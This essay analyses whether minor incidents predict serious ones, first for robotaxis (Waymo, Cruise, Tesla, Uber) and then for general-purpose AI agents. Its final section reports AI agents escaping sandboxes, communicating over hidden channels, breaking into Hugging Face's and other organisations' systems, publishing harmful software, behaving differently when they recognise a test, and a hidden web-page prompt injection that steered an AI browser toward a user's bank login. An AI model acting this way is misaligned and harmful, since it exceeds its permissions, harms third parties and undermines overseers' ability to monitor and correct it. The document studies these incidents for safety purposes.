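The standard doesn't settle which view is right. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) points out that a large set of unknown scenarios need not carry much risk, because its size reflects the number of scenarios, not their danger. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) adds that software can often handle a rare case it has never seen.

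But the standard also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently unlikely", according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review that counts 16 suggested methods for judging the remaining risk. Koopman and Wagner warn that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown scenarios could cost more than any company can afford. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) offers a way to calculate how many recorded scenarios a company needs to be confident that it hasn't missed any category above a chosen frequency. This works for common categories, but Koopman's 100,000 surprises could all be rarer than the chosen frequency.

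### Sixteen cases

The table applies four rules to the serious and high-potential cases from Uber, Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Tesla:

- A mechanism counts as seen before only if published evidence shows the same error in the same company's vehicles at an earlier date.
- The harm is the usual outcome of those earlier events.
- A rate signalled the case if minor events were unusually frequent beforehand because of the same mechanism.
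- The danger came from the response if it arose from what the car did after a collision, a correct stop or an internal fault. Otherwise it came from the first error.

| Case | Same mechanism seen before? | Harm then | Did a rate signal it? | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston trailer, 2016 | None known | – | No | First error |
| Tesla, later trailer crashes, 2019 and 2023 | Yes | Death | No | First error |
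| Tesla, Mountain View barrier, 2018 | Yes | None | No | First error |
| Tesla, emergency scenes after Culver City | Yes | None at Culver City | No | First error |
| Tesla, pedestrian in poor visibility, 2023 | None known | – | No | First error |
| Tesla, red lights and other violations, to 2025 | Yes | Mostly none | No | First error |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Operator: yes. Software: none known | None | Partly | Both |
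| Pony.ai, centre divider, 2021 | None known | – | No | Response |
| Cruise, left turn, 2022 | None known | – | No | First error |
| Cruise, dragging, 2023 | None known | – | No | Response |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | Yes | None | No | Response |
| Waymo, stop on US-101, 2025 | None known | – | No | Response |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, 2026 | None known | – | No | First error, if any |
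| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | None known | – | No | First error |
| Waymo, freeway closures, 2026 | Yes | None | No | First error |
| Waymo, officer's stop signal, 2026 | None known | – | No | Response |

The table leaves out the serious crashes that other drivers caused and Cruise's collision with a fire engine, whose cause is unclear. It also leaves out Waymo's collisions with a towed pickup, a pole and chains, which did little harm.

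Seven of the 16 cases had a known precedent, and in six of those the earlier events usually hurt nobody. Four of the seven involved Tesla's driver assistance, where the error was often simple, such as failing to stop for a large object ahead. That supports the view that speed and luck turn small errors into large ones.

The nine cases involving cars without a human driver look different. In five of them, the danger came from the car's response, and four of those five had no known precedent. In three of the five, the car had correctly stopped and then moved off. Software for handling the aftermath of a collision or an internal fault runs far less often than software for following a lane, so its errors have fewer chances to appear in a minor event. This supports Koopman, although the situations were not unusual.

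Almost no rate predicted the worst failures. For Tesla, that's partly because nobody publishes a usable rate of minor events. Waymo does publish rates, but they were favorable. When it announced its school-bus recall, it said it had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government.

Hindsight affects every row. Once someone knows how a crash happened, whether they find a precedent in the record depends on how broadly they describe the error. Uber's error probably had many precedents if it is described as "failing to yield to a pedestrian", but none is public if it is described as "discarding an object's past positions when its classification changes". The two sides of the debate may sometimes be describing the same crash at different levels of detail.

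The selection of cases is also biased because the table includes only errors that became serious or attracted attention, so it can't show how many similar errors led to nothing. An entry of "none known" often means only that the company hasn't published its logs. Coders could avoid some of this bias by reading the earlier incident reports without knowing which ones preceded a crash, but they would need access to those reports.

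### Estimating what nobody has seen

Koopman's two fleets meet surprises at the same rate, so the rate can't show which kind of world a company is in. The number of repeats can. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the repeats to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a type nobody has recorded:

$$P(\text{next failure is a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{N}$$

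Here N is the number of failures in the log and f₁ is the number of failure types that appear exactly once. Removing a failure from the log also removes its type only if no other failure is of that type. So f₁/N is the share of failures that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

Each of Koopman's fleets would record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any would appear just once, so the estimate would be close to zero. If there were 100,000 kinds, about 990 would appear just once, so the estimate would be 99%. Software testers use the same method, set out in *STADS* (2018), to estimate the risk that remains after a round of tests.

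Waymo's eight recalls are a rough real example. They cite 57 events: 16 collisions with chains and gates, 13 entries into construction zones, 12 school-bus citations, 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, two collisions with the towed pickup, and one event each for the pole, the flooded road and the officer's signal. Three types appear once, so the estimated chance that the next event is of a new type is 3/57, or about 5%. The typical error with 57 events could be as much as ten percentage points, by the bounds in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017).

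The 5% is also probably too low. Companies are more likely to recall a recurring fault than one that happened once, so the list is missing many of the one-off events the estimate depends on. NHTSA's inquiry files would be a better source. Cruise identified 2,759 reports for the inquiry into its cars, and the agency had 367 when it closed its 2024 inquiry into Waymo.

Several other things can break the estimate:

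- **Types.** Dividing events more finely creates more types that appear once. If engineers found a different cause for every school-bus citation, the estimate for Waymo would rise from 5% to 26%.
- **Independence.** The method assumes that each failure is a separate draw. Waymo's 13 construction-zone entries happened on only three dates, and both pickup collisions involved the same truck. Counting those as three occasions and one raises the estimate to 4/46, or about 9%.
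- **A changing world.** The chance of each type must stay the same. Moving onto freeways changes it, and so does repairing a fault.
- **Severity.** Every failure counts equally, so a 5% chance of a new type could account for most of the deaths.

Repairs also help explain Koopman's argument. If a company permanently fixed every type of failure it had seen, all its remaining failures would be new by definition, so unforeseen failures almost inevitably dominate once a company has fixed the common ones. The remaining failure rate matters more, and f₁/N also estimates that rate as a share of the old one. A company at 5% would have removed 95% of its failures, while one at 99% would have removed only 1%.

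The estimate may be more reliable if events follow the kind of heavy-tailed distribution that worries Koopman. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), it can be wrong by a large factor even with a great deal of data, but it becomes accurate for certain heavy-tailed distributions.

### One fault, many cars

Thousands of robotaxis with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymos at once (Yoshida, *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*). One stalled car is usually harmless, but hundreds can block fire engines and overwhelm the remote staff who are supposed to help. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) had warned in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that companies relying on near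 misses to catch faults in time must allow for the "correlated activation of edge cases".

Treating such events as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If Waymo's 13 construction-zone entries were independent, the 95% interval for the expected number would run from about 7 to 22, so the upper end would be about three times the lower. If the entries came from only three separate occasions, the upper end would be about 14 times the lower, as it is for Waymo's three serious crashes.

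Correlation between crashes can also make a clean record misleading. Suppose a fleet averages one serious crash a year. If the crashes are independent, the chance of five years without one is under 1%, so a clean five years would be good evidence that the fleet is safer than that. But suppose instead that all the crashes come from a major earthquake, which happens in 1% of years and causes 100 serious crashes at once. The fleet then has a 95% chance of a clean five years, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of safety. Koopman urges companies to plan for earthquakes and hurricanes before they experience one.

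Human drivers are not fully independent either, since black ice can make dozens of them skid in one morning. Schwall and colleagues also emphasise a large advantage of shared software, which is that what a company learns from one car can permanently improve the whole fleet. A single mistake by a robotaxi is therefore more informative than one by a human driver. If a software fault sends one Waymo past a stopped school bus, any other Waymo in the same situation would probably do the same, so the danger depends on how often the fleet meets that situation, not on how many cars the police have caught.

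## Does a safety record survive a software update?

Because the cars in a fleet share software, one update can also change how all of them drive within weeks. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come from many versions of its software, most of which it no longer uses. Those miles are good evidence that its cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but they are evidence about the current version only if it drives about as safely as the earlier ones did.

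### What an update can change

Retraining a machine-learning model may alter its behaviour in situations the engineers weren't trying to change. Waymo's 2025 school-bus fault came from a release the company had intended as an improvement. New hardware changes the data the software receives, and Waymo's federal filings now list a sixth-generation system alongside the fifth. When a company expands to a new city or to freeways, the software may stay the same while the traffic, speeds and hazards change.

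Insurers face a similar problem when they set prices. The population of human drivers changes slowly, so last year's claims are a fair guide to next year's. But in the paper on pricing, Jang calls each software release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk".

Old miles can also make a fleet look worse than it now is. Waymo had 0.85 injury crashes per million miles up to January 2025 and 0.53 in the spring of 2026. If the decline is real, the pooled figure of 0.67 overstates the fleet's current injury crash rate.

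### Why Waymo pools its releases

Waymo combines all its driverless miles, whatever software the cars were running, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group for a statistical test. It adds, correctly, that recent miles make up most of the total. The total was 127 million in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and more than half of today's miles came in the next nine months. Waymo also points out that road-safety researchers routinely pool different products. For example, the insurers' institute combines several manufacturers' automatic emergency braking systems to estimate how much the technology helps.

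Waymo says it assesses the safety of each new release separately before deploying it. It tests each candidate against twelve acceptance criteria (Waymo, 2025) and supports the decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to drive without a human. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the tests. Engineers run the candidate software through simulated scenarios and compare the total collisions and risk of serious injury with the criteria. They also list which scenarios they carried over from earlier releases and which they added because the cars will drive somewhere new.

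A near miss from 2023 may be weak statistical evidence about the 2026 software, but engineers can still turn it into a test scenario and check that every later release handles it.

The best argument for pooling crash data across software versions is that the data reflect how Waymo develops and approves software, which probably changes more slowly than the software. Waymo's injury crash rate barely changed between February 2025 and March 2026 and then fell, even though the company updated its software and its mix of cities shifted. If its approval process often let through much worse releases, the rate would probably have risen sharply at least once.

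However, a process that usually works can still let a bad release through, as it did with the school-bus fault. A good record on city streets is also weak evidence of how well the process works for freeways, where Waymo has had to withdraw its cars more than once. The comparison with emergency braking is also limited. Pooling data across manufacturers can show whether the technology is worth having, but a buyer who wants to know whether a particular model brakes properly needs data on that model.

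Simulation is a limited substitute for road miles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real driving. A simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence, and one that is harder leads engineers to look for faults that don't exist. Only 61 of the studies used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes together, and even those don't establish which differences change whether a system passes a test.

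### All the old miles or none

Suppose Waymo's next release replaces all its current software and drives for two months, about 32 million miles at the recent pace, without a serious crash. The table gives the highest serious-crash rate that is still compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence. (This limit guards only against rates that are too high, so it is a little tighter than the top of a two-sided interval.)

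| | Keep all the old miles | Start from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on release day | 3 crashes in 271 million miles | None |
| Highest plausible rate that day | One per 35 million miles | No limit |
| Evidence after two months | 3 crashes in 303 million miles | 0 crashes in 32 million miles |
| Highest plausible rate after two months | One per 39 million miles | One per 11 million miles |

If a new release's safety record starts from zero, two months without a serious crash would be enough to show that the release is safer than human drivers, who have one about every 5 million miles on comparable roads. It would take far longer to show that the release is as safe as its predecessors, which averaged one serious crash per 90 million miles. Waymo would need to drive about 271 million miles without a serious crash, as many as it has driven in total. That would take about 17 months, and Waymo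 would have replaced the release by then.

Keeping the data from earlier releases can hide a dangerous update. If the new release were ten times as dangerous as the old average, it would cause about 3.5 serious crashes in those two months. The pooled reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 95% to about 90%, and most readers would conclude that little had changed.

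### Partial credit for old evidence

Statisticians at City St George's, University of London, the University of Warwick and elsewhere have worked on a middle way called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior) and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Few assessors could defend such a detailed prior. In the conservative version, they state only a few beliefs they can defend, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and report the lowest confidence in the system's safety that any of these priors gives.

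Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the method to a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. They criticise the "all-or-nothing" habit of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. Their unit is the scenario, a short stretch of driving that the car either handles or fails. Let $X_A$ be the chance of failure per scenario in winter and $X_B$ the chance in summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

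- There is an 80% chance that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- There is an 80% chance that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- There is a 90% chance that summer is no worse than winter.

The third belief allows winter evidence to count towards summer. In the example, it is based on the share of scenarios that are adverse, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer.

The car then completes $n_A$ winter and $n_B$ summer scenarios without a failure. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, written $p_r$. For each permitted prior $F$, the answer is the share of the probability, after weighting by how well each pair of rates explains the clean record, that falls below the target. The conservative answer is the smallest such share:

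$$C = \inf_{F}\ \frac{\int_{x_B \le p_r} (1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}\,dF}{\int (1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}\,dF}$$

A simple prior that satisfies all three beliefs illustrates this. "Safe" means failing about once in 10,000 scenarios, and "unsafe" means failing slightly more than once in 1,000. The evidence is 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer scenarios, all without a failure.

| Possibility | Prior probability | Chance of this clean record | Product |
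|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both seasons | 80% | 89% | 0.710 |
| Safe in winter, unsafe in summer | 10% | 74% | 0.074 |
| Unsafe in both seasons | 10% | 30% | 0.030 |

The confidence that the car is safe in summer is 0.710 divided by the total of 0.814, or 87%, compared with 83% without the winter evidence. The clean winter is strong evidence against the car being unsafe in both seasons, but hardly any evidence against it being safe only in winter. With this prior, no number of clean winter scenarios can raise the confidence above 91%. To go higher, the assessor needs evidence from summer driving or a better reason to think that summer is no worse.

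Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and her colleagues report the same levelling-off. They calculate that after 200 summer scenarios, adding 1,000 clean winter ones raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, about as much as adding 120 summer scenarios would. A winter scenario is therefore worth roughly an eighth of a summer one on average, and each additional one adds less.

The paper's confidence figures look somewhat too high. It presents them as the lowest that any permitted prior could give, but the prior in the table gives lower figures of 83% and 87%. The paper omits the proof for brevity, so the result may depend on a further condition that it doesn't state.

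More importantly, the example assumes no failures, and its target of one failure per 1,000 scenarios is probably far too lenient for a robotaxi. At that rate, a car that encountered several scenarios per mile would fail every few hundred miles.

### When the software itself changes

The Warwick example assumes the software stays the same, and extending the method to software updates is future work. An earlier paper by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, uses an old system's failure history to assess a replacement that its makers think is better. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), also earlier, derives the least confidence an assessor can have in a new system after both old and new have run without failure, given evidence that the new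 one is at least as reliable.

The mathematics carries over easily, but the "no worse" belief is harder to justify for software. Weather and traffic records can show that summer has fewer bad conditions than winter. A company releases an update because it already thinks the update is better, so its confidence is poor evidence of improvement. It could instead check its past releases. If 3 of the last 50 had turned out worse than the ones they replaced, it would be hard to justify more than about 94% confidence that the next one will be no worse. Outsiders can't make this calculation for Waymo because it doesn't publish a list of releases with the faults each one introduced.

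An update can also be no worse overall but worse at something important. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that allows or overrides the car's planned manoeuvre. It can fail by overriding a safe plan or allowing a dangerous one. They found that an assessor who knows how many failures occurred, but not which kind, can be far too confident even when using conservative methods.

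In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to recover 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as one who ignores it. The numbers are this large because the example requires an extremely low failure rate, but crash counts that ignore the type of failure have the same problem. An update that makes a car slower to brake could eliminate ten needless stops and add one failure to stop for a pedestrian, and a simple count of errors would show an improvement.

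Salako and Muhammad say that without further extensions, their results apply only "in-between" significant updates, such as further training or a change in the threshold at which the monitor acts. In their example, each piece of evidence covers only one software version and a narrow set of driving conditions, such as version 5.2 at dry urban junctions by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. An assessor who applied this limit strictly would have to gather most of the evidence again after each significant update.

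Jang's approach is less strict because it allows for failures and doesn't require the new conditions to be no worse. It comes from credibility theory, which insurers use to decide how much weight to give a customer's own claims history. The estimated crash rate for a city is a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{city's own rate} + (1 - Z) \times \text{fleet average}, \qquad Z = \frac{w}{w + K}$$

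Here w is the number of miles driven in the city. K depends on how much cities really differ compared with the noise in each city's count. Jang's weights run from 0.12 for Austin to 0.46 for Phoenix, which implies that K is about 56 million miles. Austin's rate of 10.15 reported crashes per million miles therefore shrinks to 6.12, close to the fleet average of 5.59. This correction was useful because Jang's mileage for Austin was probably too low, and the rate based on newer figures is nearer 5.

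If releases differed from one another as much as cities do, a release would need the same 56 million miles, or about 15 weeks of driving by the whole fleet, before its own record counted for half of its estimated crash rate. Jang's model includes an effect for each software version, but the public data are insufficient to estimate it. The filings from June 2025 to April 2026 contain only three version labels, and one covers about 99% of the crashes. The release that introduced the school-bus fault and the one that fixed it almost certainly share that label.

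Jang's estimates also imply that cars under the main label crashed about 14 times as often as cars under an older one. That is hard to believe, and the gap probably arises because cars under the main label drove nearly all the miles. The model can't adjust for this because Waymo doesn't publish mileage by version.

### Catching a bad update early

Minor events can't show that a new release is as safe as the old one, but they might quickly reveal that an update has made something worse. At about 4.8 reported collisions per million miles, Waymo's whole fleet has roughly 18 a week. Like the earlier calculation for injury crashes, the table allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real change.

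| Rise in reported collisions after an update | Miles needed | Time if the whole fleet has the update | Time if a tenth of the fleet has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 2 million | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| 50% | About 6 million | 12 days | 4 months |
| 20% | About 34 million | 9 weeks | Nearly 2 years |

The last column shows what a staged rollout requires, in which a company updates a few cars first and expands as clean driving accumulates. Salako and Muhammad mention work that ties each stage to a conservative forecast of how much longer the fleet will run without a failure. A staged rollout exposes fewer people to a bad release, but the company needs just as many miles to detect it. It also allows a better comparison, because cars on the old and new software can drive the same streets in the same week, so a change in the weather or the mix of cities won't be mistaken for an effect of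 the update.

This works only if minor events rise along with the harm that matters. With the school-bus fault they didn't, since Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault. More miles would not have made it visible in the collision figures, but a rise in one specific event, cars driving past stopped school buses, revealed it within weeks.

The opposite error is possible too. If an update made cars brake earlier for people near the kerb, the cars might hit fewer pedestrians but get bumped by other drivers more often. A company that judged releases by total collisions could withdraw an update that was saving lives.

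A useful indicator therefore has to be close to the serious harm it stands for. Besides school buses, a company might count closure signs passed, hard stops with no recognised object, or pedestrians who came within a second of being hit. Each is rarer than collisions in general, so it takes longer to show a change. Tracking many indicators at once also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update would set off at least one 64% of the time. An engineer can usually dismiss a false alarm by examining the logs, but a regulator with only the totals would find that much harder.

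*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring cars after release to check whether they meet the standards on which the company based its approval. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) also links the safety case, the argument that the car is safe, to safety performance indicators, which are measures with limits set in advance. If the fleet breaches a limit, the developer may have to revise the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

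An indicator can only reveal faults that somebody thought to count. Comparing releases helps only when a new release introduced the fault. Cruise's software had contained the fault behind the pedestrian dragging for two years, so comparing the latest version with the one before it would have shown no change.

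## What carries over to general-purpose AI agents?

General-purpose AI agents are language-model systems that write code, browse the web and operate computers with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been assigned security puzzles and were looking for the answers. Agents, like automated cars, produce many small failures and few large ones, so the same methods may seem suited to studying both.

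Driving is close to the easiest case for testing whether minor failures predict serious ones. A car does one task, miles measure how much it has driven, and its speed and mass limit the harm it can do. Companies must report crashes, human drivers provide a benchmark, and Waymo's cars alone have driven 271 million miles without a driver. Even those miles were too few to show whether Waymo's minor and serious crash rates move together.

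### Six conditions

General-purpose agents don't have a single task, and they have no operational design domain unless someone imposes one. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that databases of AI incidents span many industries and lack investigators like aviation's. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists both a patrol robot that drove homeless people away and a helpline chatbot that told people with eating disorders to diet, and a ratio of one to the other would mean nothing.

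An engineer can estimate how much harm a 4 mph scrape would have done at 40 mph, but an AI agent's potential for harm has no natural limit. It depends on what the agent's accounts can reach, how many copies are running and how soon somebody notices. In one case in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), harmful software that a Claude model published ran on 15 outside computers in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model hadn't targeted.

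In July 2025, only China and the European Union had laws requiring incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). A coalition of more than 120 organisations has since proposed an exchange whose members would disclose unauthorised access and data breaches by AI agents (Axios, *Tech giants are pushing for a new AI agent incident reporting framework*).

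Where companies don't have to report incidents, counts depend largely on what reaches the press. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well press reports track automated-car incidents by comparing the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies had to report to California. The database had up to four incidents a month and the state up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two counts was only 0.12. Some of the mismatch arises because the database also covers supervised Teslas and crashes in other states. But press counts of AI agents' failures are probably worse, because those failures are less visible than car crashes.

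There is no human benchmark, because nobody knows how often human security testers given the same puzzles would stray into a third party's servers. An average person would also be an odd comparison for the roughly 1,200 agents in the July incident (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Agents come closest to meeting the sixth condition, volume. They do a great deal of work, and most of it leaves a log, but people have examined little of it for failures.

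### Runs instead of miles

Anthropic, at least, has published enough data to calculate a rate. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation in the same test, so it is safer to count those four as one incident, which makes three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs. The 95% interval for that rate is about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, the same fourteenfold range as for Waymo's three serious crashes.

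A run is also a much less uniform unit than a mile. One of the six runs included scans of roughly 9,000 outside targets, yet it counts the same as a run that ended after a few commands. The rate depends heavily on the test setup. Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access open by mistake, and closing it would cut the rate sharply without changing the models.

The most useful thing about this denominator may be when Anthropic calculated it. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't start the review until July 23, and it found all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. On July 28, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the Hugging Face attack the first cyberattack "we've seen" that AI had conceived and carried out. Two days later, Anthropic disclosed its own cases. The order in which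 people learn of incidents therefore can't show whether the smaller ones happened first.

The largest relevant collection is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, but it doesn't give the total number of agent runs, so it can't be used to calculate an incident rate. Eighteen are the most interesting cases from METR's own tests, and 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models. Anthropic supplies nearly half the list largely because it published more.

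### What came before the break-in

The July attack had clear precursors. The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both in late May |
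| June 26 | Gained administrator access to an internal service | An alert came the next day, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4 | Overloaded that service until it failed | Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service |
| July 8 | Restored their message channel and internet access | None until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | None until July 19 |
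| July 19 | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to the agents, and by the next day to the link with Hugging Face |

Two months before the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident, the same kinds of behaviour had appeared at OpenAI and done much less harm. These are better precursors than the public records of Uber's or Cruise's software contain. Media reports cited in IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* suggest that OpenAI had also been warned about its training approach, much as Robbie Miller had warned Uber about its operators.

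OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The people who handled the July 5 repair didn't know what the internal team had seen in May. It is harder to judge the on-call staff who let the test continue in June, because we don't know how many similar alerts had led to nothing serious, and there may have been many. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME, "Internally, related incidents have been happening for a while."

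OpenAI also found something like a warning signal in the rate of misbehaviour. During a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they should not have been in and communicated without permission. Training sometimes rewarded them for it. But OpenAI measured these rates after the attack, with monitors it had tuned to catch this behaviour, and this is a single case. The rise would be stronger evidence that such rates predict attacks if OpenAI showed that they had stayed flat in models that never attacked anyone.

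### The lessons that hold

None of this supports assuming a fixed ratio of small incidents to large ones, or comparing laboratories by incidents per run. An incident rate can still be useful within one laboratory that repeats the same tests on each new model, as a robotaxi company can repeat a fixed route.

Incidents can be sorted by what they could have led to without calculating a rate. METR scores each of its 44 incidents for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. It sets the tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, which is similar to sorting falls and cuts by their potential to cause serious injury. In five of the 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from a security policy institute, similarly places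 three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of a scale for loss of control. These classifications are judgements, as they are in factories. METR uses Claude Opus 4.7 to place incidents within each tier, and seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's document about that model.

Looking for a shared mechanism also works, and in the July case it was fairly easy to find afterwards. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 puzzles in the test, but these made up 93% of the puzzles that the agents discussed on their message channel. The agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways around them. Any laboratory could search its other tests for the same pattern.

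Outsiders can't do this with public data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that such data leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browsing history, which may be sensitive. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a database in which each entry must describe the mechanism of the incident, which most existing databases don't require.

Even with the logs, people may disagree about the cause. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access. That reading is reasonable but also convenient for Anthropic. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone can't show that a model knowingly meant harm, and that researchers who investigate alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

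Checking that fixes hold matters even more for agents than for cars. OpenAI finished its repair on July 8, and its agents were back on the internet the same day. Waymo's cars also repeated dangerous behaviour after repairs, but they don't search for ways around an update. An agent stuck on a puzzle may try one route after another, so closing the route it used last time achieves much less than a similar fix would in a car. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

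Evidence about one model may not apply to the next, just as a robotaxi's record may not apply after a software update. The new model may be safer or less safe. In Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautiously interprets this as a sign of improvement, but the models were doing different tests. More capable models can also do harm that older ones couldn't, so an older model's clean record may only show that it lacked the skill.

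### When the agent can recognise a test

Driving software doesn't behave better because an inspector is watching. An agent might, and then its failure rate in tests would be misleading.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run in 1,000 during real work, but in only one in 100,000 when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the laboratory will measure about one failure per 9,200 runs. An update that raises recognition to 99% would lower the measured rate to about one in 50,000, even though the agent would still misbehave in one run in 1,000 during real work.

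The 2026 incidents show that the error can also go in the opposite direction. Anthropic's models did things to real companies that they might not have done if their instructions hadn't described a simulation. One model wrote in its reasoning that publishing its harmful software would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the internet wasn't real. OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how the test would be scored. Most already had the right answers, but they expected a stricter check than the one OpenAI was using, and kept attacking Hugging Face without raising their scores.

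Investigators may learn little from a minor test incident about what an agent would do elsewhere unless they can work out how it interpreted its situation. With a car, they need to know only what its sensors detected and how its software responded.

### When someone chooses the inputs

Attackers write text to mislead AI agents, whereas nobody lays out a construction zone to confuse a Waymo. For example, Tech Policy Press describes instructions hidden in a web page that sent the AI browser Comet to a user's banking site to extract login details.

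Deliberate attacks break the link between exposure and risk. If one web page in a million contained text that could hijack an agent, a mileage-style estimate would make the danger look tiny. But an attacker who discovers that the text works can put it in front of as many agents as possible the same day. A long record without such incidents may mean only that nobody has tried. Publishing a near miss also carries a risk that it doesn't carry on the road, since the report may help attackers as well as engineers.

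*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that security incidents need different records from accidents. These records should include what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated the task to it, and what it exchanged with other agents, so that investigators can trace where a breach began. Keeping them for every agent at a bank, for example, could be expensive.

### Is driving a good model?

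Abraham and colleagues use automated vehicles as an example of good incident monitoring. California had both mandatory collision reports and mileage data, and a handful of companies ran identifiable fleets under permits. After the 2018 death in Tempe, Uber suspended testing and regulators investigated. With deepfakes, by contrast, thousands of people had copied the tools before any regulator took an interest, and nobody could recall the tools. To estimate their use, Abraham and colleagues had to rely on the number of users who had bookmarked the code online.

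OpenAI and Anthropic run their own agents, hold the logs and can withdraw a model, as Waymo can withdraw its cars from a freeway. But OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to become similarly capable soon. A developer can't withdraw a downloadable model after releasing it.

Abraham and colleagues also think that experts can judge the stage a risk has reached even without mileage data. To demonstrate this, they used press reports to identify Waymo's and Cruise's arrival in California and Cruise's exit. But they already knew that history, and they acknowledge that the method identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying danger.

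Another argument for the comparison doesn't depend on statistics. In Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony. They say that, as far as they know, only people with OpenAI's consent have examined the July attack. The Tempe investigation supports their case because it uncovered the discarded tracking history and the delayed brakes from a single crash.

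One argument against relying on driving is that other industries fit AI agents better. Wei and Heim drew on nine industries, none of them road transport. They found pesticides a useful parallel because the harm reaches many people through long supply chains and reports come from farm workers, doctors and poison centres. *Beyond Training* (2026) favours aviation as a model for incident reporting, but warns that no historical model is a complete template.

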